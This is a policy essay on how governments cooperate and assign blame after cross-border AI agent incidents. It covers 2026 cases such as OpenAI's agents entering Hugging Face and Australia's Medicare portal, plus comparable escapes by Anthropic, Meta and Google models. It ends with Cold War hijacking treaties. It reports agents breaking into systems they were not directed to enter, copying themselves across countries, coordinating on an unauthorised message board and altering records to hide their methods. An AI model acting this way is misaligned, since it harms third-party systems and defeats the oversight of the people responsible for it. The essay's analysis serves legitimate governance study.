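# International cooperation and blame after cross-border AI agent incidents

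## What counts as a cross-border AI agent incident, and what states can do about it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act on computers and networks over many steps. A cross-border AI agent incident occurs when an agent does harm in a country other than the one where its developer or operator is based. Such incidents became news in 2026. In July, OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models under test had escaped a supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Experts responded by calling for better testing and more dialogue between the United States and China, as Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*. In another of the year's incidents, an OpenAI agent breached the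 portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Governments have dealt with cross-border harm before, from hijacked aircraft and smallpox to criminal hacking networks and cyberattacks by other states. In some cases they contained the problem together, while in others they mostly accused each other. It is unclear which they would do if AI agents that nobody controls began to spread through several countries at once. How governments respond to an AI agent incident will depend largely on its type, and above all on whether anyone still controls the agent.

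### Three kinds of incident

Most of the publicly known cases of 2026 involve a company's own agent escaping a test. These agents are rogue in the sense that they act outside the control of whoever built or deployed them, and no person directs the harmful act. But the company can usually still switch the agent off, and it has the records of what happened. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, found three such incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. That search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, an intrusion into someone else's systems that had gone unrecognized since January even though the company had complete logs. It then notified everyone affected.

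Some specialists dislike the word "rogue" for these cases. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, argues that the agents did what their training rewarded and that the test environments had very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne calls the Hugging Face break-in negligence. The victim has to clean up either way, but the distinction matters for assigning blame. If the cause is negligence, there is a company to sue or regulate, and the government of the country where it is based has the power to do so.

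A criminal or a state can also use an agent as a tool. A person then picks the target, or at least releases the agent on purpose, and computer crime law applies much as it does to other malicious software, but that person can be hard to find. Bell Canada, a telecommunications company, said in November 2026 that an "agentic threat actor" had stolen data on its business customers and that it did not know who was behind the theft, according to a brief item in the newsletter *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages* (Coleman, 2026). The phrase suggests that AI tools were involved but leaves open whether anyone was directing them, though theft of customer data looks like the work of someone who wanted it. Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* consider attackers who use AI a more immediate worry than AI systems moving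 around the internet on their own.

An outbreak here means rogue agents with no operator copying themselves to new machines across several countries faster than defenders remove them. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported one. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that agents have already broken out of test environments and into other people's systems, but that full escape remains hypothetical. The lack of reports is limited evidence that no outbreak has occurred. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with agents' capabilities, and the delay in finding Anthropic's fourth incident supports that view.

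Laboratory evidence that agents can copy themselves has grown quickly. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave a model one instruction, and it copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had made the target machines easy to enter and left them undefended. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's experiments, small models managed the separate steps of spreading between household devices but struggled with the whole sequence. It also reports that Anthropic expected these models to replicate by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the past rate. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control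 from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rating the evidence on replication as "speculative", but they considered only systems available up to mid-2025.

An incident can change from one kind into another. A criminal may release a self-copying agent and then lose the ability to recall it, or be arrested while the copies keep running. A company's escaped agent may find computing power that the company does not own. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technology risks, described to ABC News how an agent might rent capacity from a cloud provider that does not know its customer is an AI. The developer could then no longer turn it off. For the first hours or days, while governments are deciding whether to contact or accuse each other, defenders in the affected countries probably could not tell a runaway agent from a deliberate attack.

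### Why borders matter

The experiment by Air and colleagues illustrates how many countries one incident can involve. It used an open-weight Qwen model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese company Alibaba develops Qwen, and Hugging Face, a US company, hosts the model for download. The copies ran in four countries. If this had been a real outbreak, the Finnish police could have seized the machine in Finland, but they would have had no power over the one in India, which could have gone on to infect other machines in Finland and elsewhere.

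International law separates the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. A state may make it a crime to break into computers on its territory, even when the intruder is abroad, but it may not send police into another country to arrest the intruder or seize a server unless that country consents or a treaty allows it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, laid down this limit in the *Lotus* case in 1927. Governments still dispute how far the limit restricts remote action, such as deleting harmful software from a foreign machine over the internet.

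Within its own borders, a government can order internet providers to block traffic, warn the owners of infected machines, seize servers, and require a developer under its jurisdiction to hand over logs or suspend a model. For anything else, it needs help from other states. The formal route is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another for evidence or for action against a suspect. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. Informal contacts between police are faster, but they still take days more often than hours.

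Companies can sometimes act where police cannot. A cloud provider can close an account in any country where it does business, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access to it everywhere. But neither can shut down a copy of an open-weight model running on a hijacked television box. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic said that AI models that copy themselves onto such devices would be hard to shut down because there is "no centralized point to shut off". Someone would have to disable every copy, so the country least able to clean its machines could set the level of safety for the rest. Economists call this kind of shared safety a weakest-link public good.

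### Technical, legal and political attribution

Attribution is a finding about who is responsible for an incident. The word covers three different exercises, and governments often misunderstand each other because they confuse the three.

When an attack uses ordinary malicious software, technical attribution means trying to establish where the attack came from and who wrote or sent the software. With an AI agent, investigators also try to establish which machine it ran on, which model it used, and who started it and with what instructions. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. If investigators recover the model from an infected machine, they may well be able to say who made it. But if the model is open-weight, they learn almost nothing from this about who launched the agent, since anyone could have.

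Legal attribution means deciding whether the law treats conduct as that of a particular person, company or state. It requires the technical facts and additional proof, such as evidence that an official gave an order. Political attribution is a government's decision to name a culprit in public. No court supervises that decision. A government may publish its evidence or keep it secret, and it may know who was responsible but say nothing, to protect a source or a trade negotiation. From here on, blame means a public accusation meant to impose negative consequences on a state or company. It may be based on sound attribution or on almost none.

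Technical attribution was easy in the Anthropic cases because the developer had the transcripts and chose to disclose them. For outbreaks, there would probably be no such record. Uuk and colleagues note that the most severe incidents may be impossible to detect, attribute or recover from, so they regard incident monitoring as necessary but insufficient. A government under pressure to explain an outbreak might therefore have to either admit that it does not know the cause or make an accusation it cannot prove.

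### What a state answers for

The basic rule of state responsibility is that a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its ministries, armed forces and intelligence services, and of people it instructs, directs or controls. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, set out the rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts and governments widely treat as the standard statement of the law. A state is not responsible for the conduct of private people merely because they are its citizens or act from its territory.

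The test for control is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken international law by arming, financing and training the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But the court did not attribute the rebels' own abuses to the United States, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

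A state that uses an agent as a weapon falls within this rule, because the officials who launch it are organs of the state and the agent is their instrument. A criminal's agent falls outside it, unless the criminal was working under a government's direction. The rule hardly applies to a rogue agent, which is neither an organ of the state nor a person. By definition, nobody is directing the harmful act, so no chain of command connects it to a government. The developer is normally a private company, and a government that licenses or even subsidizes a company does not direct what the company's escaped software does.

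Responsibility is harder to assign when an intelligence service releases an agent against a single target and the agent spreads far beyond it. A state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their instructions, and the release was certainly the state's act, so a victim would argue that the state is also responsible for everything that followed. The state would reply that software exceeding its instructions is different from an official doing so. No international court has ruled on the point.

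National law is somewhat better placed. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, argues that the law can handle many of the mistakes that agents make, and that the harder questions begin when delegation turns into loss of control. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) describes responsibility for an AI that acts alone as an untested legal question. Some tests have now begun. According to Coleman, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its escaped agents. Such a suit needs a defendant within the court's reach, and after an outbreak there might not be one. In disputes between states, lawyers would more likely turn to due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps against serious harm to others that it knows is coming from its territory.

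### Five questions for comparing cases

No outbreak has been recorded, so evidence about how governments would behave has to come from older problems, none of which matches exactly. It helps to treat joint action and blame as separate outcomes, because they can occur together. Technical agencies in two countries can exchange lists of infected machines in the same week that their foreign ministries trade accusations. A government may also cooperate closely with its allies to blame a rival. Five questions help identify the conditions that pushed governments toward joint action or blame in each case.

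1. Does every government see itself as a likely victim? If so, each gains from containment, whoever started the trouble. An agent that infects cheap devices everywhere might meet this condition. A break-in at one foreign company does not.

2. Is a state suspected of authorship? A suspected government has reason to withhold evidence that could convict it, and its accusers have reason to withhold whatever would show how much they know. The suspicion does this damage even when it is wrong.

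3. Who holds the means of containment? If a handful of companies or police forces can stop the harm, they can act without waiting for general agreement. If every country has to clean its own machines, one that cannot or will not do so becomes a safe haven.

4. What does cooperation cost in sovereignty or secrets? Sending a list of infected addresses costs little. Letting foreign investigators examine a government network costs much more, as does explaining how an intelligence service came to know where an agent began.

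5. How fast must the response be? The laboratory chain took less than three hours to cross three borders, on machines chosen for their weakness. Anthropic expects real replicators to spread slowly and to rely on poorly secured equipment, Reuters reported. Slow spread would leave time for negotiation and formal requests, while a fast outbreak would leave governments with whatever contacts and powers they already had. Slow does not mean brief, however. Anthropic also advised preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay", in the words that ABC News quoted, and governments would then have to keep cooperating for years, through whatever other quarrels they had in the meantime.

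## OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare portal and the other incidents of 2026

On 24 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an AI agent belonging to OpenAI had broken into a government website three months earlier. The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up figures on health spending. Most other incidents that AI companies disclosed that year affected private firms, so this one shows most clearly how a government reacts when a foreign company's agent gets into its systems. It is also unusually well documented, because on 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to Parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman.

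### From the break-in to the announcement

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from those documents. OpenAI had set an internal model to research medical spending without the safeguards usual in its public products. The model first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, it got into the Medicare portal, which is run by the agency Services Australia.

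| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and notify the national cybersecurity centre | 88 |
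| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Accounts of the date differ. Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers began the task on 18 June. That fits the documents, because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in. Some early reports gave 18 July, including the Associated Press story in AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). This was evidently a mistake, but it made OpenAI's delay look a month shorter than it was.

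OpenAI accounts for most of the 97 days. Its security team found the break-in only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and the company then took at least another 29 days to notify Australia. It emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which nobody monitored around the clock. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday and stayed in the inbox for 35 and a half hours.

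The Australian government was also slow to respond. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia's staff handled it like any report of a weakness in a website. They spent several days checking whether the weakness was real and began repairing it. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, who manages the government's response to serious incidents, heard nothing for nine days, and neither did the Australian AI Safety Institute or the prime minister's office. Once the news had spread through the government, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. Gallagher said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI's technical briefing, two days before Albanese spoke.

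The damage was small. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. The agent had read some internal program files and settings and written a small test file to the server. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the impact as "relatively minor" in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), and said elsewhere that the government had since published the information. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported on the day of the announcement that the agents might also have compromised three other government systems. By October, OpenAI had given notice of a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

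### Whom Canberra blamed

Albanese publicly blamed OpenAI. He and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were both in New York for the UN General Assembly, and they spoke by telephone before the announcement. Albanese said afterwards that he had told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern", that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government, and that an email to a public mailbox was unacceptable. The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026) reports that Altman admitted the company had not done enough.

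Albanese did not accuse the United States when he announced the breach, and neither did Marles in the remarks that news agencies carried. Marles came closest when he called the breach a warning about technology "being developed without safeguards and without guardrails". OpenAI develops its models in the United States, so a listener could hear this as criticism of American policy, but Marles named no government.

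Australia and the United States were already disagreeing about AI that week. Australia had joined more than 20 other countries in a statement calling for AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control. President Trump then told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, as AAP News reported in *'Wait and see'*. Albanese did not use the Medicare breach to argue that American policy had harmed Australia. Before the breach became public, reporters had asked him about Trump's speech, and he said he would wait and see what came of Trump's meeting with President Xi of China. He kept to that tone afterwards. Trump and Xi met that week, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

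In his speech to the General Assembly the day after the announcement, Albanese called the Medicare breach unacceptable and presented it as a reason for Australia to set standards for AI. The Queenslander's *'Only do it together'* (2026) reports that he told other leaders "we can only do it together" on problems such as AI and climate change. He also used the speech to argue for an Australian seat on the UN Security Council in 2029 and 2030, which gave him another reason to sound cooperative.

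Within days, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also got into sites belonging to the US education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. OpenAI disputed that this was a breach and described it as further evidence of the technology acting unpredictably. Albanese said the news was not surprising and that it was up to OpenAI to explain why there were now several cases. By this point, an accusation against Washington would have made little sense, because American officials had not directed the agent and their own systems had been entered too.

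It is harder to establish whether the US government helped. In his opening statement, Albanese credited the forensic investigation to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and named only Australian bodies as members of the taskforce that would review the incident. The decisive information came from OpenAI. The US government may still have helped, since the directorate routinely exchanges intelligence with its US counterpart and neither agency usually announces it. But it had little to do, because OpenAI held the logs, had already found the break-in and was willing to talk.

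### What Australia did next

Albanese's taskforce brought together his own department, the Signals Directorate, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and the Office of AI. He asked it to urgently review the incident and whether the government's procedures suited incidents caused by AI, and to consider changing the law and referring the matter to the federal police. The inquiry would also examine why Australia's security agencies had not detected the break-in themselves. Meanwhile, Services Australia closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

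OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised to set up its own task force in Australia, drawing on local experts. It also offered to fund government security work with credits from a $1 billion fund that it had used mainly in the United States. Five days after calling OpenAI's conduct unacceptable, Albanese described the company as "constructive and open", according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

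A parliamentary committee on AI had meanwhile called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, instead of Altman. At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologised again and said the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, judged that Altman's absence spared the company some publicity. Anthropic told the committee it had searched its own transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

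The more lasting effect is likely to be legislation. The government expects to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, and the breach has strengthened the case for it. Even before the breach, reporters expected the law to require companies to report rogue agents to the affected departments and to the Signals Directorate. Such a rule would address the failure in September, when a company wanted to report an incident but did not know, or did not bother to find out, whom to tell.

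### Reactions to the other incidents

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which it disclosed in July, was much larger. According to TechSpot, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the case and counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, where they shared over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Some experimented with altering their records to hide how they completed their tasks.

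Both companies were American, so the reaction stayed mostly within American politics. On 23 July a White House official said the president's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters (2026). Members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits of the most powerful models. In a letter of 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) questioned how rigorously OpenAI secured and monitored its test environments. In another letter, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked OpenAI to publish its logs and to say whether it or Hugging Face had noticed the break-in first.

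Much of this correspondence was about disclosure. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, why it had not disclosed this, and when its safety committee had heard about the breaches (Blumenthal, 2026). OpenAI emailed Services Australia the same day, US time. The company was under pressure at home over late disclosure when it told Australia about an intrusion it had recorded four weeks earlier, though there is no evidence that Blumenthal's letter prompted the email. The following week, OpenAI announced a new framework for tracking and disclosing such cases.

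Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic did not think the error excused the models. It concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Testers working for the UK government separately reported another incident.

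Meta and Google had similar cases, reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026). By the end of September, four of the leading American developers had confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' real systems. This makes it hard to treat the Medicare breach as one company's lapse, and it helps explain why Albanese responded by arguing for international standards as well as criticising OpenAI.

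Officials in the United States and Australia blamed the developer, and they were angrier about late disclosure than about damage. Albanese said more about the delay and the mailbox than about the statistics. But disclosure did not protect companies from regulators. Anthropic published its own incidents and still faces an investigation in Europe.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

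The European Commission, the EU's executive, has gone further than the Australian or US government in using existing law. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

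The Commission can do this because both companies sell their models in the EU, and it does not need to show that a particular victim was European. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August).

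Whether the Act applies to these incidents is less clear. Some lawyers argue that the companies' testing is exempt because the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal model, and the other companies' agents also escaped during tests, so on a plain reading the companies have a good argument.

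The Commission has at least two replies. First, the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and a government website in use is a real-world setting. The companies would answer that the Act uses this phrase to mean planned trials, and that nobody planned for these agents to leave the test. Second, the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That wording would make little sense if nothing a developer did before release could count. But these duties, too, apply to models that a company has placed on the market, and the Commission might have to show that the escaped model was a version of one already on sale.

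The dispute matters beyond Europe because most of the 2026 escapes that companies have disclosed happened during testing. If the exemption covers them, the strictest AI law in force will not apply to this sort of incident until a model goes on sale. If it does not, the Commission will in effect supervise how American companies run tests in the United States. That could turn a case against a company into a quarrel between governments. The US government has already called Australia's planned social media reforms censorship that would treat American companies unfairly, according to AAP News, and it could say something similar about a large European fine.

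### Who is liable when nobody intended the break-in

Australia's government has said it will pursue criminal charges if possible, but at the end of September it had not yet determined who was legally responsible. The main obstacle is intent, which the cybercrime treaties also require. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a person commits the basic offence of unauthorised access only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. OpenAI's researchers asked for figures on medical spending, and as far as anyone has shown, none of them knew the agent had entered the portal until long afterwards.

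Marles compared the agent to someone climbing a fence. "It wasn't asked to," he said, giving this as the reason for concern. In a criminal court, the defence would use the same fact to argue for acquittal.

Prosecutors could try to charge the company itself. The Criminal Code lets a court attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, which is a broader rule than many countries have. But prosecutors would still have to show that an employee, officer or agent of the company committed the prohibited act. "Agent" here means somebody with authority to act on the company's behalf. A court would have to interpret the word very broadly to include software, and criminal courts are reluctant to broaden definitions against a defendant.

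Negligence looks like a better description of what happened. OpenAI chose to run a model without its usual safeguards and with live internet access. How serious a failure that was depends on what the company already knew about such models. The Medicare break-in came about a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the company could say that it had not yet had a clear warning. METR and Redwood Research did not investigate earlier training incidents, so it is still unclear what OpenAI knew by 19 June. The excuse of having had no clear warning would be much weaker for any intrusion after August, when OpenAI's security team had the Medicare case on record.

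A civil claim for negligence requires damage but not intent. Australia had to investigate, close a portal and move data, but common-law courts are cautious about compensating purely financial losses. The credits OpenAI offered may be worth more than a court would award. Australia would also have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where courts will generally enforce a foreign award of compensation but not a foreign fine. California avoids this problem in its own suit against OpenAI because the company is based in the state, so the first useful ruling on liability may well come from there.

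Legislators can avoid much of the problem by penalising decisions that people made. No one at OpenAI chose to enter the Medicare portal, but someone there chose when and where to write to Services Australia. A company that misses a reporting deadline is liable regardless of what its agent intended, which is probably why governments have turned to reporting rules so quickly.

### Why an outbreak would be harder

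Australia's response was orderly. The prime minister named the company responsible, the company apologised, and within a week both were talking about working together. Several features of the case made this easy, so we shouldn't expect the same after an outbreak.

Australia knew whom to blame because OpenAI told it. In the 83 days before OpenAI's email, no Australian agency had noticed any sign of the intrusion. If the Signals Directorate had found traces of it on its own, it would have had an unexplained break-in at a government health agency, and foreign intelligence services would surely have been among the suspects. Even after Albanese had named OpenAI, a journalist at the press conference asked whether a state was behind it. In an outbreak, there might be no developer to answer that question.

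The alliance between the two countries probably helped, but perhaps less than it seems. In 2013 Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, called President Obama to complain that American intelligence had apparently tapped her phone, and the next year Germany told the CIA's chief in Berlin to leave the country. Allies do blame each other when they suspect a government agency, but Australia did not suspect one. A company from a rival country would be a harder case. If the same email had come from a Chinese developer, many in Canberra would have doubted that the intrusion was an accident, and Albanese might not have been able to settle the matter with a phone call.

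The harm was also slight enough for Albanese to wait. He announced the breach five days after his office learned of it, and used the time to establish the facts and speak to Altman. If the agent had taken patients' files or shut down payments, he would have had to explain the incident to the public much sooner and with less information.

Above all, there was nothing left to contain by the time Services Australia opened the email. The agent's task had been over for months, and the remaining work was to repair one website. The case is therefore good evidence about blame but very weak evidence about joint containment. The delay in reading the email is still discouraging for containment. It lasted about thirteen times as long as the self-copying model in Air and colleagues' experiment needed to reach three other countries, even though the sender was cooperative, the recipient was friendly and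 nobody disputed the facts.

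## Aircraft hijacking: how Cold War rivals agreed to extradite or prosecute, 1963–1973

In December 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union voted for the same treaty against hijacking. Just over two years later the United States and Cuba, which had no diplomatic relations, each agreed to return or try hijackers who arrived from the other. All three governments had earlier sheltered or excused hijackers when it suited them. Hijacking is a better test than the Medicare breach of whether rivals will cooperate against people neither controls, because the breach involved two allies and a company that reported itself.

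### Hijacking as an escape route

From 1947, people fleeing the new communist governments of Eastern Europe began forcing pilots to fly them to the West. Western governments gave them asylum, and the United States told Czechoslovakia that it had no legal basis for sending a hijacker back. The United States treated Cuban hijackers the same way after Fidel Castro took power in 1959. It gave asylum to one group of nine even though a guard had died in the hijacking.

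On 1 May 1961, an armed passenger forced an American airliner to fly to Havana, and others tried the same that summer. Members of Congress responded by accusing Castro of organising the hijackings, and one wanted a naval and air blockade. Che Guevara, then a Cuban minister, told an adviser to President Kennedy that Cuba had nothing to do with the hijackings and suspected one of the hijackers of working for the CIA. A House subcommittee later investigated and heard no testimony that Cuba had promoted them.

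In August 1961 Cuba proposed that it and the United States return hijackers to each other. Kennedy's officials refused, probably because they would have had to return people they regarded as refugees. The two governments agreed only to return planes and boats, and Cuba generally did so. John Irwin, a senior State Department official, told President Nixon in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Under Secretaries Committee* that by late 1970 hijackers had taken almost sixty American planes to Cuba without the loss of a life or an aircraft.

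### Three aviation conventions

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sponsored three treaties on crime aboard aircraft. The first, the Tokyo Convention, signed in 1963, gave the country where an aircraft is registered jurisdiction over offences on board. It also required the country where a hijacked plane lands to restore it to its commander and let the passengers and crew continue their journey. American negotiators had wanted a duty to extradite and punish hijackers, but other governments did not accept one. The convention came into force only on 4 December 1969, when the wave of hijackings was at its height.

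The Hague Convention, signed on 16 December 1970 and in force from 14 October 1971, dealt with the hijackers themselves. It made seizing an aircraft in flight by force or threat an offence, and it obliged governments to punish the offence severely. A country that found a hijacker on its territory had to extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors, a duty lawyers call "extradite or prosecute". The duty applied "without exception whatsoever", so a government could not let a hijacker go out of sympathy for his cause.

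But the wording was a compromise. Governments promised to submit the case to prosecutors, who had to treat it like any other serious crime but could decide that the evidence was too weak. Courts could pass light sentences. A government could refuse to extradite someone it considered a refugee, as long as it referred the case to its own prosecutors. The convention contained no penalty for a country that ignored it.

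It did not cover sabotage either, because someone who hid a bomb in a suitcase had not seized control of an aircraft. The Montreal Convention of 23 September 1971 extended the extradite-or-prosecute rule to people who destroy aircraft, plant explosives on them or damage navigation equipment. It came into force on 26 January 1973, according to the University of Oslo's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (1971).

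The table shows these dates with US aviation officials' approximate counts of hijacking attempts worldwide. Other counts differ by a few attempts.

| Year | Attempts worldwide | Measures against hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 35 | ICAO's assembly asks for a study of hijacking |
| 1969 | 87 | Tokyo Convention in force (December) |
| 1970 | 83 | Hague Convention signed (December) |
| 1971 | 58 | Montreal Convention signed (September); Hague Convention in force (October) |
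| 1972 | 62 | |
| 1973 | 22 | US passenger screening and Montreal Convention in force (January); US–Cuba memorandum (February) |

### Why Moscow and Washington voted together

By March 1970, ICAO's legal committee had a draft of the Hague Convention. The United States had reversed its old policy and was trying, without success, to persuade other governments to deny asylum to hijackers. Objections came from Britain, Denmark, South American governments accustomed to sheltering dissidents, and Algeria, which had taken in hijackers from several militant groups.

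On 6 September 1970 the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, a Marxist group, seized several airliners bound for New York. It took an American and a Swiss plane to Dawson's Field, a desert airstrip in Jordan, and brought a British one there three days later. The hijackers demanded the release of prisoners held in Israel and Europe. They removed the passengers and then blew up all three planes. European governments now had citizens among the hostages, and support for a strong convention grew.

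On the first day, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in the Soviet Union also instructed American diplomats to ask for Soviet intervention if any of the planes landed in Baghdad. None did, but the instruction shows that the Americans thought their main rival might help.

The Soviet Union had so far stayed out of the Tokyo Convention because it wanted to decide for itself what counted as air piracy (Gilbert, *Article Review 121*, 2019). Most hijackers of the period flew from capitalist countries to socialist ones, and in the University of Kansas' *First Soviet hijacking triggers insights into Cold War boundaries* (2019), the historian Erik Scott describes the Soviet attitude to hijacking abroad as rather tolerant.

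But Soviet citizens had started hijacking planes too. The underground dissident journal A Chronicle of Current Events reported in *Attempted plane-hijacking, October 1969* (1970) that prosecutors had charged a brother and sister with trying to hijack a flight from Leningrad to Tallinn in June 1969. On 15 October 1970, five weeks after the hijackings to Jordan, Pranas Brazinskas and his teenage son seized an Aeroflot flight, killed the flight attendant Nadezhda Kurchenko and forced the pilot to land in Turkey. It was reportedly the fourth attempt to hijack a Soviet airliner and the first to succeed, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Soviet Plane Hijacked to Turkey*.

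Two months later the Soviet delegation voted for the Hague Convention. Hansard (1970), the record of the British Parliament, gives the result as 73 in favour, with Algeria and Chile abstaining. The Soviet Union, the United States, Israel and Jordan were among the first fifteen countries to become parties.

It is hard to know how much the Aeroflot hijacking mattered by itself. The timing is consistent with some influence, and Irwin's memorandum mentions the Soviets' "hard and loud demands" for extradition. Moscow also had reason to like the treaty because it might close an escape route for citizens who were not free to leave. The Americans mainly wanted to protect passengers. The treaty suited both governments because it defined the offense by the act, regardless of motive. It did not get the hijackers returned to Moscow, however. The Brazinskases spent years in limbo in Turkey and eventually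 settled in the United States.

### The United States and Cuba

Cuba refused to sign the Hague Convention. Its president publicly blamed hijacking on American racism and the Vietnam War. A Cuban delegate to ICAO said that Cuba wanted a bilateral agreement that treated it as an equal, which is probably a better explanation for the refusal. A Cuban law of September 1969 already allowed the government to return hijackers to any country that would do the same, although Cuba kept the right to grant asylum.

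The first American offer to Cuba set the same terms for both governments but would have favored the United States in practice. Henry Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* recommended a draft under which each government would return hijackers but could keep its own nationals and anyone to whom it gave asylum. The secretary of state expected most hijackers from Cuba to qualify for asylum, so Cuba would have got few of them back. Cuba wanted the agreement to also cover people who left the country illegally and exile groups that raided its territory. American officials would not treat leaving Cuba without permission as a crime.

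Cuba's interests then changed. Castro was trying to repair relations with other Latin American governments, whose planes were also being diverted to Havana, and the hijackers now arriving were more often extortionists than revolutionaries. On 10 November 1972 three fugitives seized a Southern Airways plane, collected about $2 million and threatened to crash it into the nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They shot the co-pilot and flew to Havana, where police arrested them. Within days, Cuban radio announced that the government was ready for a broad agreement. According to the State Department, Cuban and Swiss officials met on 25 November to discuss a Cuban draft. The agreement took effect on 15 February 1973.

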